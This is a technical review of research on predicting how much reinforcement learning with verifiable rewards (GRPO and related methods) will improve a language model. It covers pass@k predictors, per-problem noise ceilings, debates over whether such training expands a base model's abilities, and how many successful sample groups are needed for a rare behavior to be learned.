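These models can be compared by loss because they all predict the same held-out games. Comparing them is also easier than comparing fine-tuned versions of a single model, because the study varied pretraining compute by a factor of up to 1,000. Over such a range, almost any measure of quality would improve along with the final score. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern for a one-billion-parameter mathematics model trained on 10 to 200 billion tokens. Most of their runs ended before performance levelled off, so the formula describes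 the early part of GRPO and cannot predict the highest score a model would eventually reach.

### Using a short training run as a test

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a predictor that requires some training. The researchers train a model with GRPO but reward answers that match the majority of the model's own answers, whether or not they are correct. This often helps at first, because the majority answer is right more often than a typical single answer. Eventually the model can become confident in wrong answers. The predictor, called the "model collapse step", is the training step at which the accuracy of the rewards falls below 1 percent. The later this step comes, the more the model should benefit from ordinary RLVR.

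He and colleagues tested this on seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, measuring each model's gain on the 2024 AIME problems after one pass of RLVR over about 17,000 training problems. The collapse step followed these gains closely, and more closely than pass@k did. They graph the comparison but report no correlations, and with only seven models, one or two exceptions could change the ranking of the predictors.

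This test used pass@256 minus pass@1, not the pass@k measure that did well in the fine-tuning experiments. Suppose two models both have a pass@256 of 80 percent, but one has a pass@1 of 10 percent and the other 40 percent. Pass@256 predicts the same final result for both, whereas the difference predicts a much larger gain for the first. The study therefore does not show that the collapse step predicts final scores better than pass@256 does.

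Finding the collapse step for all seven models took 662 training steps, or about 1.19 billion generated tokens. The full RLVR runs would need 5.6 times as many. But repeated sampling would need only about 0.38 billion tokens for the seven models, assuming the same response length and 256 responses to each of the 30 AIME problems. He and colleagues count it as an advantage that the method needs no correct answers. The training doesn't need them, but it is hard to see how a developer could check the accuracy of the rewards without them.

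### Predicting which problems improve

Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, asks whether any measurement made before training can identify the problems on which a model will improve. A weak correlation between a measurement and the gains could mean that the measurement is poor or that the gains are mostly random. To separate these explanations, Duan collected 18 training runs, most of them by different research groups. Eight started from the base model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and ten from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Sixteen produced publicly released models. Duan trained the other two by distillation from a stronger model instead of RLVR.

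The test used competition problems that each base model solved at least once but in fewer than 10 percent of attempts. For most problems, Duan drew 256 responses from the base model and 64 from each trained model. Duan defined the gain as the rise in the share of correct responses. The main analysis covers 156 problems for the DeepSeek model and 249 for the Qwen model. For Qwen, Duan set aside problems on which more than a quarter of the base model's responses had no final answer, because much of the improvement on those could come from learning the answer format.

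If different runs improve the same problems, the gains are at least partly predictable. Duan turns this into a noise ceiling, the highest correlation with the average gain that any predictor could be expected to reach:

1. Divide the runs into two equal groups and average each problem's gain within each group.
2. Calculate the rank correlation between the two sets of averages, and average it over all possible divisions. Call the result r.
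3. Estimate how reliable the average over all runs is with the Spearman–Brown formula, R = 2r/(1 + r). The formula corrects for the fact that each group contains only half the runs.
4. Take the square root of R.

With r = 0.68, for example, R is about 0.81 and the ceiling is 0.90. The ceiling is √R because the average gain is the sum of a part that all runs share and a remainder specific to these runs. R is the fraction of the average gain's variance that comes from the shared part, so even a perfect prediction of that part correlates with the average at only √R.

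Using only runs with no common ancestry, Duan found ceilings of 0.89 for the DeepSeek model and 0.90 for the Qwen model, so different groups using different algorithms had largely improved on the same problems. But only 28 percent (DeepSeek) and 36 percent (Qwen) of the variation in a single run's gains was shared with the other runs. Sampling error accounted for another 5 and 7 percent, and the rest was specific to the run.

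Duan then compared the average gains with measurements available before training. Several of these required a correct solution that the base model had not written, so Duan took solutions from a larger model of the same family. The correlations cover the 127 and 191 problems that the larger model could solve:

| Measured before training | DeepSeek model | Qwen model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's pass rate | 0.19 | 0.29 |
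| Average log-probability per token of a correct solution | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Log-probability of the whole solution | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Log-probability of its least likely token | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Larger model's pass rate | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| All signals combined by a linear model | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Noise ceiling | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The base model's own pass rate, which developers often use to select training problems, was one of the weakest predictors. The log-probability of a whole solution predicted better than the average log-probability per token, possibly because it also reflects the solution's length. Longer solutions were associated with smaller gains, especially for the DeepSeek model. The larger model's pass rate was the most consistent predictor, although it contains no information about the base model.

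The share of predictable variance that a signal explains is its squared correlation divided by R. The larger model's pass rate explains 30 percent (0.52²/0.95²) for the DeepSeek model and 24 percent (0.45²/0.91²) for the Qwen model. Combining all the signals did not improve on this, so most of what future runs will have in common remains unexplained.

A model already trained from the same base predicts results better than measurements on the base model do. Duan held out each run in turn and predicted its gains from those of a single checkpoint with a different ancestry. The correlation between predicted and actual gains averaged 0.52 for the DeepSeek model and 0.34 for the Qwen model. The best base-model measurement reached 0.36 and 0.17, and the larger model's pass rate reached 0.38 and 0.22. The existing checkpoint predicted gains better than the best base-model measurement in 17 of the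 18 cases.

Part of this advantage comes from how gains are calculated. If the base model happened to do badly on a problem when Duan sampled it, every run's gain on that problem looks too large, so the runs appear to agree more than they do. When Duan used separate base-model samples for the two runs, the correlations fell to 0.37 and 0.28. The existing checkpoint still did better than the larger model's pass rate, which reached 0.28 and 0.21, but by a smaller margin.

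The checkpoint has to come from the same base model. On 152 problems that both base models sometimes solved, the two models' average gains had a correlation of only 0.25. A developer training a new base model for the first time therefore has no such checkpoint. The results also come from two models with 1.5 billion parameters, so larger models might behave differently.

### Final accuracy and gain

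Duan's signals explained 54 and 58 percent of the predictable variance in accuracy after training, about twice the share they explained for gains in accuracy. Final accuracy is easier to predict because it is the starting accuracy, which is already known, plus the gain.

Suppose starting accuracy varies between problems with a standard deviation of 20 points, and training adds a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 points. Starting accuracy then correlates at 0.97 with final accuracy but not at all with the gain. A developer could use it to predict almost exactly which problems the trained model will solve most often, but not which problems training will improve most.

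Duan's results for the DeepSeek model show this difference at every level of difficulty:

| Base model's pass rate | Problems | Correlation with final accuracy | Correlation with gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 percent | 156 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| 10 to 50 percent | 192 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| Above 50 percent | 543 | 0.90 | −0.79 |

The correlation with gain is strongly negative for easy problems because a model that already succeeds 95 percent of the time can gain at most 5 percentage points.

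The distinction between final score and gain also applies to whole models. Bansal and colleagues also pretrained a 4-billion-parameter model on the same data. It scored higher on MATH than the smaller model both before and after GRPO, but its gain was no larger. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the smaller model's pretraining substantially increased its gain. The final score matters when choosing a model to deploy, and the gain matters when deciding whether to pay for a training run.

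### Comparing the tests

The studies differ in what they predict, so their correlations do not form a single ranking:

| Study | Sample | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | 10 to 17 fine-tuned versions per experiment, two models | Final pass@1 | Rank correlation of 0.92 to 0.98 for pass@64, 0.90 to 0.94 for held-out loss, 0.69 to 0.78 for pass@1 |
| Aphale and Liu | 15 checkpoints of one programming model | Highest pass@10 during GRPO | 0.69 for entropy, 0.57 for pass@64, −0.54 for pass@10, −0.75 for pass@1 |
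| Bansal and colleagues | Pretraining checkpoints of models with 1 and 4 billion parameters | Final pass@k | Higher with higher starting pass@k; no correlation given |
| Shen and colleagues | 36 combinations of pretraining and GRPO in chess | Final pass@1 | Predictable from pretraining loss |
| He and colleagues | Seven models from three families | Gain in accuracy | Collapse step closer than pass@256 minus pass@1; no correlation given |
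| Duan | 18 runs on two base models, 127 and 191 problems | Average gain on each problem | 0.52 and 0.45 for a larger model's pass rate, 0.43 and 0.32 for sequence log-probability, 0.19 and 0.29 for pass rate |

Pass@64 has the best support for ranking fine-tuned versions of the same model, because it correlated positively with results after training in every experiment that measured it. Held-out loss is a good alternative if all versions learned from the same kind of data, and it takes much less compute to measure. None of these studies tested the coverage profile or importance sampling, although both could in principle detect differences that 256 samples per problem would miss.

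### Why the correlations do not carry over to single problems

Pass@64 predicts final scores with a correlation above 0.9, but the success probability of a single prompt can fail to predict that prompt's result after training. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) reports on two AIME 2024 problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B each solved in 14 of 128 attempts. After a long RLVR run called ProRL, the model solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none.

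Sampling error cannot explain this difference. Yang split the trained model's attempts at each problem into two halves of 64. The model solved the first problem 53 times in one half and 52 in the other, and it never solved the second. The starting rates are less certain, since 14 successes in 128 attempts could come from a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 18 percent, but a difference within that range is unlikely to explain final rates of 82 percent and zero.

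Averages hide this variation. Suppose one checkpoint solves each problem 10 percent of the time, and training raises that rate to 80 percent on half of the problems and lowers it to zero on the rest, for an average of 40 percent. A better checkpoint starts at 20 percent on each problem, and training raises the rate to 80 percent on 70 percent of the problems and lowers it to zero on the rest, for an average of 56 percent. The starting rate ranks the two checkpoints correctly, but it can't predict which problems will improve, because all problems within a checkpoint start at the same rate.

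Checkpoints also differ in ways that affect scores both before and after training. For instance, more pretraining raises both a model's starting pass@k and its final score, so the two are highly correlated across checkpoints. Comparing problems within a single checkpoint removes this source of correlation, because the pretraining is the same for every problem.

Single-problem estimates are also noisier than benchmark averages. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* used separate samples from the same small model to identify the problems it solved at most 10 percent of the time, then compared the resulting sets. Agreement, measured as the number of problems in both sets divided by the number in either, was only 0.63 to 0.73 with 8 to 16 responses per problem. The paper projects that an agreement of 0.90 would take 242 responses per problem. This noise weakens any forecast based on a few samples, but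 it is not the main reason for Duan's low correlations, since most of those pass rates came from 256 responses.

The missing information seems to be how the model responds to training. *Beyond Solvability* (2026) describes a way to measure this directly, by evaluating every task before and after a short trial run of reinforcement learning. Tasks with similar pass rates improved by substantially different amounts, and these differences recurred across separate training runs. A trial run takes more compute than sampling from the base model, and the resulting estimate is specific to one training method. A trial run is most useful to a developer who has already decided to train and wants to know which tasks to concentrate on.

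## Can training reach behavior that the base model is not seen to produce?

Some researchers treat a base model's pass@k as a limit on what RLVR can achieve, as well as a predictor of it. They think RLVR only makes a model's existing solutions more likely, so a problem that the base model never solves in hundreds of attempts will stay unsolved after training. If that were right, a developer could cancel a run after sampling from the base model and finding no successes.

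### The base model's lead at large k

The main evidence comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, by Yue, Chen and colleagues. For mathematics, they compared base models (Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 7B, 14B and 32B) to versions that other researchers had trained using GRPO. They drew 128 responses to each problem on most benchmarks and 1,024 on small, hard ones such as AIME 2024. They made similar comparisons on programming problems and mathematics problems with images.

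The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

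Yue and colleagues checked whether lucky guesses explained these results by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5 percent of the time. On GSM8K, the base model produced at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME, after removing problems whose answers the model could guess without reasoning, they found that the base model produced a sound solution to 5 of the 6 problems they could judge, and the trained model to 4 of 6.

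RLVR usually makes a model's output less varied, so sampling both models at temperature 0.6 could put the trained model at a disadvantage. Raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's improved its pass@k slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large k.

Network size does not seem to cause the limit. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on solutions written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every k.

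To see whether the choice of algorithm mattered, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, using six algorithms. They tested the results on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH-500. All figures are percentages:

| Model | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH-500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 96.2 |
| GRPO | 25.1 | 68.3 | 97.2 |
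| PPO | 26.8 | 69.2 | 97.2 |
| ReMax | 23.8 | 67.5 | 96.6 |
| RLOO | 28.1 | 69.2 | 97.4 |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0 | 69.7 | 96.8 |
| DAPO | 26.5 | 67.0 | 96.4 |

These figures don't support a strict ceiling. At k = 256, three of the six trained models match or slightly beat the base model on Omni-MATH, and all six beat it on MATH-500. But the differences are tiny, since 0.1 points on Omni-MATH is a single problem. In the table, training more than doubled pass@1 but hardly changed pass@256. Longer training lowered pass@256 on Omni-MATH, from 68.3 percent at 150 steps of GRPO to 63.9 percent at 450, while pass@1 rose from 25.1 to 28.3 percent.

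### Which crossings are real?

A researcher who wants to show that two pass@k curves cross needs evidence that the trained model scores higher than the base model at one k and lower at a larger k. Separate error bars at each k are not enough, because all the points come from the same responses. Yang therefore calculates a confidence band that covers the whole curve of differences between the two models at once.

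On a set of 1,000 problems, all four GRPO-trained models from Yue and colleagues' main comparison appeared to fall behind their base models, at values of k between 25 and 74. The confidence band confirmed only the crossing for Qwen2.5-7B, and no longer did so after a correction for the number of models tested. The other crossings could still be real, because an effect this small can take thousands of problems to detect.

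The token limit also affects the result. For DeepScaleR, an RLVR-trained model with 1.5 billion parameters, Yang found no crossing with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, an unconfirmed one with 16,000 and a confirmed one with 32,000. At the lowest limit, 31 percent of the base model's responses were cut off, compared with 12 percent of the trained model's, so the test underestimated what the base model could solve.

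### Trained models that stay ahead

Supporters of the opposite view often cite ProRL, a 2025 project that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for an unusually long time on varied tasks. ProRL reports that this training let the model solve problems that the starting model could not. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes the expansion as appearing on tasks where the starting model did poorly, specifically puzzles with shapes made of letters.

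Competition mathematics gives a different picture. Yang tested ProRL and three other models on 1,060 problems that did not overlap with DeepScaleR's training data, with 128 responses per problem and a limit of about 32,000 tokens. The table gives each trained model's lead over its starting model, in percentage points:

| Trained model | Parameters | Lead at k = 1 | Lead at k = 128 | Confirmed crossing |
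|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 1.5 billion | 7.6 | −2.0 | Yes, between k = 11 and 61 |
| ProRL | 1.5 billion | 11.4 | −2.1 | Yes, between k = 12 and 63 |
| AceReason-Nemotron | 7 billion | 5.3 | 0.8 | No |
| Skywork-OR1 | 7 billion | 3.7 | −0.1 | No |

ProRL may therefore have expanded what the model solves on puzzles while slightly reducing what it solves on competition problems. Even with a negative lead on the competition problems, the trained model solved some that its starting model did not. The lead at k = 128 is the share of problems that only the trained model solved minus the share that only the starting model solved. The starting model alone solved 33 problems, so a lead of −2.1 points implies that the trained model alone solved about 11.

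Curriculum training has produced larger gains at high k. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained five models in three rounds. In each round, they drew up to 256 responses per problem to find the limit of what the model could solve. A stronger model then wrote solutions to 20 problems. The model being trained could solve half of these only after more than 32 attempts, and the other half were just beyond its ability. They fine-tuned it on these solutions and continued with GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty.

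Pass@256, averaged over two years of AIME problems and MATH-500, rose by 9.8 points, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The stronger model's solutions could have introduced methods that the trained model would not have found, so this is not evidence of what reinforcement learning can do alone. It does show that a few dozen outside solutions can be enough to move the limit.

The clearest case without a teacher in the reinforcement learning stage comes from formal specifications, which state precisely what a program must do. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AUXSPEC*, fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B to write specifications in the proof language Lean, then continued with reinforcement learning. They compared the models before and after this last stage on 300 new problems, with up to 256 samples for each:

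| Solved by | Problems |
|---|---|
| Both models | 256 |
| Only the trained model | 33 |
| Only its starting model | 1 |
| Neither | 10 |

The trained model solved 88.2 percent of the problems within 8 samples, more than the 85.7 percent that the starting model solved within 256. If the two models were equally capable, a split at least as uneven as 33 to 1 would occur by chance about four times in a billion.

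The result concerns the reference model, which had already been fine-tuned on about 19,500 examples. The original Qwen model solved 14.3 percent of the problems within four samples. This rose to 40.7 percent after fine-tuning and 84.3 percent after reinforcement learning.

The starting model's curve was also still rising, by 4.3 and then 2.7 points over the last two doublings of k. If each further doubling added two thirds as much as the one before, the curve would level off at about 91 percent, still below the trained model's 96.3 percent. This extrapolation is rough, and the starting model would probably solve some of the 33 problems with more samples.

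Judging errors could also account for part of the gap. Language models made some of the acceptance decisions, and when two authors reviewed 100 accepted specifications, they confirmed 90.

### Learning without an initial success

When the 27-billion-parameter model wrote specifications, 37 percent of its groups of attempts contained no success. With a pass/fail reward, the model would have learned nothing from those groups. Wang and colleagues instead gave 0.1 for a specification that did not compile, 0.2 for one that compiled but failed its tests, and 1 for one that passed every check. Rewards then differed within 88 percent of the groups with no success, so the model could still learn which failures were closer to passing.

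Sun and colleagues tested partial credit on a task with no observed success. They invented a programming language based on Manufactoria, a puzzle game about sorting robots by the colored tape they carry, so the pretraining data could not have included solutions written in it. The model had to write programs that accept any tape containing a given color sequence. Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 128 attempts at each of the 100 test problems. With at least 12,800 failures and no successes, its average success probability was probably below 0.023 percent.

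Training with a pass/fail reward made no progress. The researchers then tried two stages:

1. For about 100 steps, they rewarded the share of test cases that each program passed. This reward soon stopped improving, and very few programs passed every test.
2. They switched to a pass/fail reward. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1 percent of programs passed. The rate then rose suddenly, and the trained model went on to solve the whole test set.

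Partial credit in the first stage only had to raise the success rate enough for the model to learn the full solution from the pass/fail reward. Each training step used 768 responses, so even a success rate of 0.01 percent would produce a success about once every 13 steps.

Starting with easier tasks also worked, but only when they were closely related to the target task. Instead of giving partial credit, Sun and colleagues trained the model on basic puzzles and then on one of two intermediate types of similar difficulty. Puzzles about matching color patterns prepared it for the target task, but puzzles that treated colors as binary digits did not. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), a model trained on a mixture of easy and hard graph searches eventually solved all of them, including hard ones that the base model could not solve. The paper suggests that the model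 learned reusable skills from the easy searches, such as following a branch to its end and backtracking.

Training a model on separate skills can also help it combine them. In another experiment, Sun and colleagues trained a model to write six kinds of bouncing-ball simulation, such as those with gravity or a moving container. The model then solved 60 to 70 percent of problems that combined two of these features, up from almost none before training. It still failed nearly all problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as recognizing starting conditions that make the motion repeat exactly.

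Partial credit can also fail. On a harder type of Manufactoria puzzle, the model learned to pass a few more test cases but never wrote a fully correct program. But partial credit can help even when the starting model occasionally succeeds. On the film quotation task, Clay and colleagues found that Qwen3-1.7B, which began at about 0.5 percent, failed to learn from a sparse reward but reached nearly 50 percent with a denser one. The starting probability alone could not have predicted both results.

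### Sharing strategies between prompts

A mathematical model by Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, explains why training might raise pass@1 and lower pass@k at the same time. It treats a language model as choosing among a fixed set of strategies that it uses for all prompts. If w_j is the probability of choosing strategy j, and q_xj is the chance that this strategy solves prompt x, then

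p(x) = Σ_j w_j q_xj.

Training changes only the choice of strategy. After an amount of training τ, the probability of choosing strategy j is proportional to

w_j × e^(τ f_j),

where f_j is the strategy's average success over all prompts. A strategy that works on many prompts therefore gains probability at the expense of one that works on few, even if the second is the only way to solve certain prompts.

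Suppose strategy A solves 80 percent of prompts half the time and never solves the others. Strategy B solves only the remaining 20 percent, also half the time. The base model chooses A with probability 0.9, and training makes A 100 times more likely relative to B:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| p(x) on A's prompts | 0.45 | 0.499 |
| p(x) on B's prompts | 0.05 | 0.0006 |
| pass@1 | 37.0% | 40.0% |
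| pass@4 | 76.4% | 75.0% |
| pass@100 | 99.9% | 81.1% |
| pass@10,000 | 100.0% | 99.9% |

The curves cross between k = 3 and k = 4. The two models are almost level again at k = 10,000, which suggests that training did not destroy the ability to solve B's prompts, although the gap at k = 100 could give that impression.

Liu proves that if each strategy is the only way to solve some prompts, any rise in pass@1 must lower the success probability on at least one prompt. This alone doesn't make the curves cross, but they must cross if the hardest prompts also depend entirely on strategies with below-average success, as B's prompts do here.

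Now suppose the base model chooses A only 30 percent of the time, so A's prompts are harder than B's. If training triples the odds of choosing A, the success probability rises from 0.15 to 0.28 on A's prompts and falls from 0.35 to 0.22 on B's. Pass@1 rises from 19 to 27 percent, and the trained model has a higher pass@k than the base model at every k, even though it does worse on B's prompts.

Liu shows that the curves cross at most once if training preserves the order of the prompts from easiest to hardest. If training changes that order, the curves can cross more than once, so the model that leads at k = 256 may not lead at k = 10,000.

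Liu uses these conditions to reconcile the crossings found by Yue and colleagues with ProRL's reported expansion, attributing the difference to whether the losses reach the hardest prompts. The evidence is thin because it consists of published curves measured at five values of k. In Zhou's results for Qwen2.5-7B, for example, GRPO led on Omni-MATH by 14.9 points at k = 1 and 3.0 at k = 64, but trailed by 0.8 at k = 256. On MATH-500, the curves did not cross within that range.

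Liu also concludes that reinforcement learning cannot widen the range of problems a model solves without some loss elsewhere. But this follows partly from Liu's assumption that training can neither improve a strategy nor create a new one. A model that learns to follow branches through a graph more reliably is improving a strategy, which Liu's formula cannot represent.

### A new ability or a very rare old one?

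Without a sampling cut-off such as top-p, a language model gives every possible text some probability, so it could in principle produce any solution. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually form a correct solution if the number of samples were astronomically large. The practical question is whether the starting model would produce one within the samples drawn during training.

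A test with 256 samples can't settle this question, because the base model's success probability on a problem, p(x), could still be about 1 percent even if every sample fails. In Yue and colleagues' comparison of algorithms, 450 training steps drew about 230 responses to each of the 2,000 training problems. If p(x) stayed at 0.002 for a problem, the base model would have a 60 percent chance of failing all 256 attempts, yet training would have a 37 percent chance of finding at least one success. Yue and colleagues also trained at temperature 1 but evaluated at 0.6 with top-p sampling, which can exclude solutions that appear during training.

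*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* follows problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts and finds that a non-trivial fraction become solvable during ordinary RLVR. However, the unchanged base model would also solve some of these problems if sampled again. Researchers who select unsolved problems therefore need to resample the base model as a control, and only successes beyond its resampled rate would be evidence that training had an effect.

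Drawing more samples helps answer this question, and Yang did so for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 3,000 problems. Four GRPO-trained versions fell behind the base model at around k = 200 and were still 10 to 17 problems behind at k = 4,096, but all four confidence bands there include zero, so they may have been level with it. A version fine-tuned on reference solutions was 24 problems ahead at k = 4,096, and its band excludes zero. Forecasts from 256 samples per problem got the sign of the difference at k = 4,096 wrong for two of the five versions.

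When a solution is too rare to appear in thousands of samples from the base model, the trained model can help estimate how likely the solution was before training. The trained model succeeds often, so it can serve as the proposal for importance sampling. An estimate of one in 30,000 would suggest that the base model already had the ability but rarely showed it, while an estimate of 10⁻³⁰ would suggest that ordinary sampling could never have found the solution. The estimate can be far too low if the base model usually solves the problem in a way that the trained model no longer uses.

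Yue and colleagues used a simpler method, measuring the perplexity of the trained model's responses under the base model. For two AIME problems, it was low, similar to that of the base model's own most typical responses. They concluded that the base model could already produce this reasoning. But perplexity is an average per token, so it can be low even when the response depends on one step that the base model almost never takes.

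Repeating the training with a pass/fail reward, without partial credit or easier tasks, would also help show whether the base model could already produce the solution. If it does so once in every 100,000 attempts, for example, some runs should find the solution after roughly that many attempts and then improve. If these runs keep failing well beyond that point while runs with partial credit succeed, training probably assembled the solution in stages.

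Whether a behavior is new to a model can be a matter of degree. Suppose a solution requires three independent skills, each of which the base model shows in 1 percent of responses. The model would produce the whole solution about once in a million attempts. If training on easier tasks raises each skill to 90 percent, it would succeed about 73 percent of the time. Before training, a developer who tested only for complete solutions would almost certainly find none, but a few hundred samples would be enough to detect each skill separately.

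## When is a rare behavior learned in training, and when is it lost?

Training can strengthen a behavior only after one of the sampled responses shows it. In the simplest version of GRPO, a response's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of its group. If one response in a group of eight succeeds, the average is 0.125, so the success has an advantage of 0.875 and each failure has −0.125. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero, so the rewards from that group don't change the model.

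### How often a group contains a success

As with pass@k, the chance that a group of G independent responses contains at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^G.

When the success probability p is small, the chance that a group of G samples contains a success is close to G × p, as *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. Doubling a small p therefore nearly doubles the number of groups with a success. With p = 0.001 and G = 8, about 0.8 percent of groups contain one. A group also needs at least one failure for comparison, so the chance that it gives any learning signal is 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G, which is highest at p = 0.5.

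Groups without a signal are common. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) puts their share at 44 percent for groups of eight, based on published training data. In one of Aphale and Liu's runs, the share peaked at 85 percent.

The average success rate can hide how many prompts provide no training signal. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026), the model always failed on 57.5 percent of prompts and always succeeded on another 22.5 percent, so 80 percent of prompts provided no signal. If every prompt had a success probability of 0.3 instead, only about 6 percent of groups of eight answers would provide no signal.

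Some RLVR methods discard these groups and sample replacements. This fills the batch with useful groups, but finding each success still takes 1/p responses on average. Another approach gives the model hints to make successes more common. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) draws additional guided responses when a whole group fails. Suppose p is 0.0001 and guided responses succeed 5 percent of the time. Eight ordinary responses followed by eight guided ones would include at least one success about 34 percent of the time, compared with 0.16 percent for 16 ordinary responses. The model would still have to learn to succeed without the guidance.

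### Counting successful groups in a puzzle world

One successful group is rarely enough to establish a behavior. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how many successful groups it takes, using simple text puzzles. In a typical puzzle, a locked chest blocks the way out of a room, and the player has a key and a hammer. Normally the key works 80 percent of the time and the hammer never works. But in 5 percent of puzzles the lock has changed, and only the hammer works. A failed attempt with the key looks the same whether or not the lock has changed. The probability that it has changed is 21 percent after one failure with the key and 57 percent after two, so a good player switches to the hammer after the second failure.

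The researchers trained small language models from scratch, most with 10.7 million parameters, on 9 million games each. Because they generated the games themselves, they could vary how often a player switched tools after two failures, from once in 23 such decisions to once in 23,000. They then trained the models with GRPO, rewarding them for leaving the room in time, and checked whether the models had learned to switch for nine pairs of obstacle and tool.

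Of an initial 210 runs, 138 learned to switch for none of the nine pairs, 53 for all nine, and only 19 for some. When the switch appeared once in 23 decisions in the training games, 21 of 30 runs learned it for most pairs. When it appeared once in 232 decisions or less often, none of 90 runs did. Training reduced the probability of the rare switch by between a quarter and a half, because the key usually worked and kept earning rewards.

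The nine pairs probably improved together because they all require the same skill of trying the other tool after the usual one fails. In one run, the model never tried the other tool on one of the pairs during training, yet its probability of doing so on that pair rose by 93 percentage points.

To predict which runs would learn, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues calculated the number of successful groups each run could expect. For every puzzle, they found the probability q that the untrained model would switch at the right time and win. This is much lower than its overall success rate, since most wins come from the key. They calculated the model's probability of switching directly, because sampling would almost never have produced a switch in the rarest cases. If a run presents each puzzle m times, the expected number of successful groups is

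D = the sum of m × [1 − (1 − q)^G] over all puzzles.

Across 400 runs, the chance of learning to switch approximately followed

1 − exp(−exp(−5.75 + 3.47 × log₁₀ D)).

This gives a 10 percent chance with about 10 expected successful groups, a 50 percent chance with about 35, and a 90 percent chance with about 80.

Counting successful attempts instead of groups with a success gives worse predictions, because a second success in the same group adds little. With 102,400 attempts, 9 of 10 runs learned to switch when the groups had four attempts each, but only 1 of 10 did when they had 256. The larger groups covered just 400 puzzles, of which about 20 would have a changed lock, so at most about 20 groups could succeed by switching.

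Presenting the same 400 puzzles eight times raised the number of runs that learned the behavior from 1 of 10 to 10 of 10, because each repetition creates a new group. Repetition also helped when the number of groups was held constant. In that case, 6 of 10 runs learned the behavior with each puzzle presented once, and 10 of 10 did with each presented 32 times. The formula does not capture this benefit because it uses the untrained model's q, but q increases as the model trains on a puzzle.

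Some apparent failures to learn occurred because the training budget was too small. With four or eight times as many attempts, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that the training games had shown only once in 232 decisions. The formula predicted 15.1, but the researchers had included these runs when fitting it. Restarting training worked less well than continuing it. In one long run, 9 of 10 models learned to switch, but only 3 of 10 did in any of eight short runs with the same total budget.

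### Applying the count to a rare behavior

Suppose a behavior has a starting probability of 0.0001 and the group size is 16. The chance that a group contains a success is 1 − 0.9999¹⁶, or about 0.0016. Reaching 35 expected successful groups therefore takes about 35/0.0016, or 22,000 groups. The table repeats the calculation for other starting probabilities:

| Starting probability | Chance of a success in 16 responses | Groups for 35 expected successes | Responses |
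|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56% | 63 | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 2,200 | 35,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.16% | 22,000 | 350,000 |
| 0.00001 | 0.016% | 219,000 | 3.5 million |

For very rare behaviors, the group size hardly affects the number of responses needed, because two successes almost never fall in the same group. At p = 0.0001, groups of 256 would take about 354,000 responses, compared with 350,000 for groups of 16. At p = 0.01, groups of 256 would take about 9,700 responses, compared with 3,800 for groups of 16.

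These numbers illustrate the method and are not a forecast for a real model, because the threshold of 35 depends on how the model is trained. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues repeated some of their tests with twelve changes to the training recipe. With lower learning rates or a simpler optimizer, runs needed two to three times as many successful groups. A strong KL penalty, or dividing advantages by their standard deviation, raised the requirement by about half. The group count remained the best predictor throughout, but the researchers could not reliably predict the threshold for recipes outside the range they tested.

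Nobody has yet tested the threshold on a large pretrained model. The researchers tried their puzzles on OLMo-3-7B but could not run the training experiment, because even the model's final version won only 60 percent of normal games. Most of its failures were due to invalid replies.

### Coverage collapse

Calculating the expected number of successes from the starting probability assumes that the behavior doesn't become rarer during training. Huang and colleagues prove that the behavior can become rarer even if the base model shows it often and the average reward keeps rising, which they call coverage collapse. Their proof concerns REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method that PPO and GRPO build on. REINFORCE raises the probability of each sampled response in proportion to its reward.

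They illustrate the problem with a model that has 102 possible responses to one prompt:

| Response | Reward | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 0.0625 |
| Second best | 0.8 | 0.333 |
| 100 others together | 0 | 0.604 |

The average reward starts at 0.33. As in Geodesic's toy models, updates are proportional to probability times advantage. This product is 0.042 for the best response and 0.157 for the second best, whose higher probability outweighs its lower reward. The second-best response therefore gains probability faster and ends up with much of the total. By the time the average reward approaches 0.8, the best response has an advantage of only 0.2 and a very small probability, so progress almost stops.

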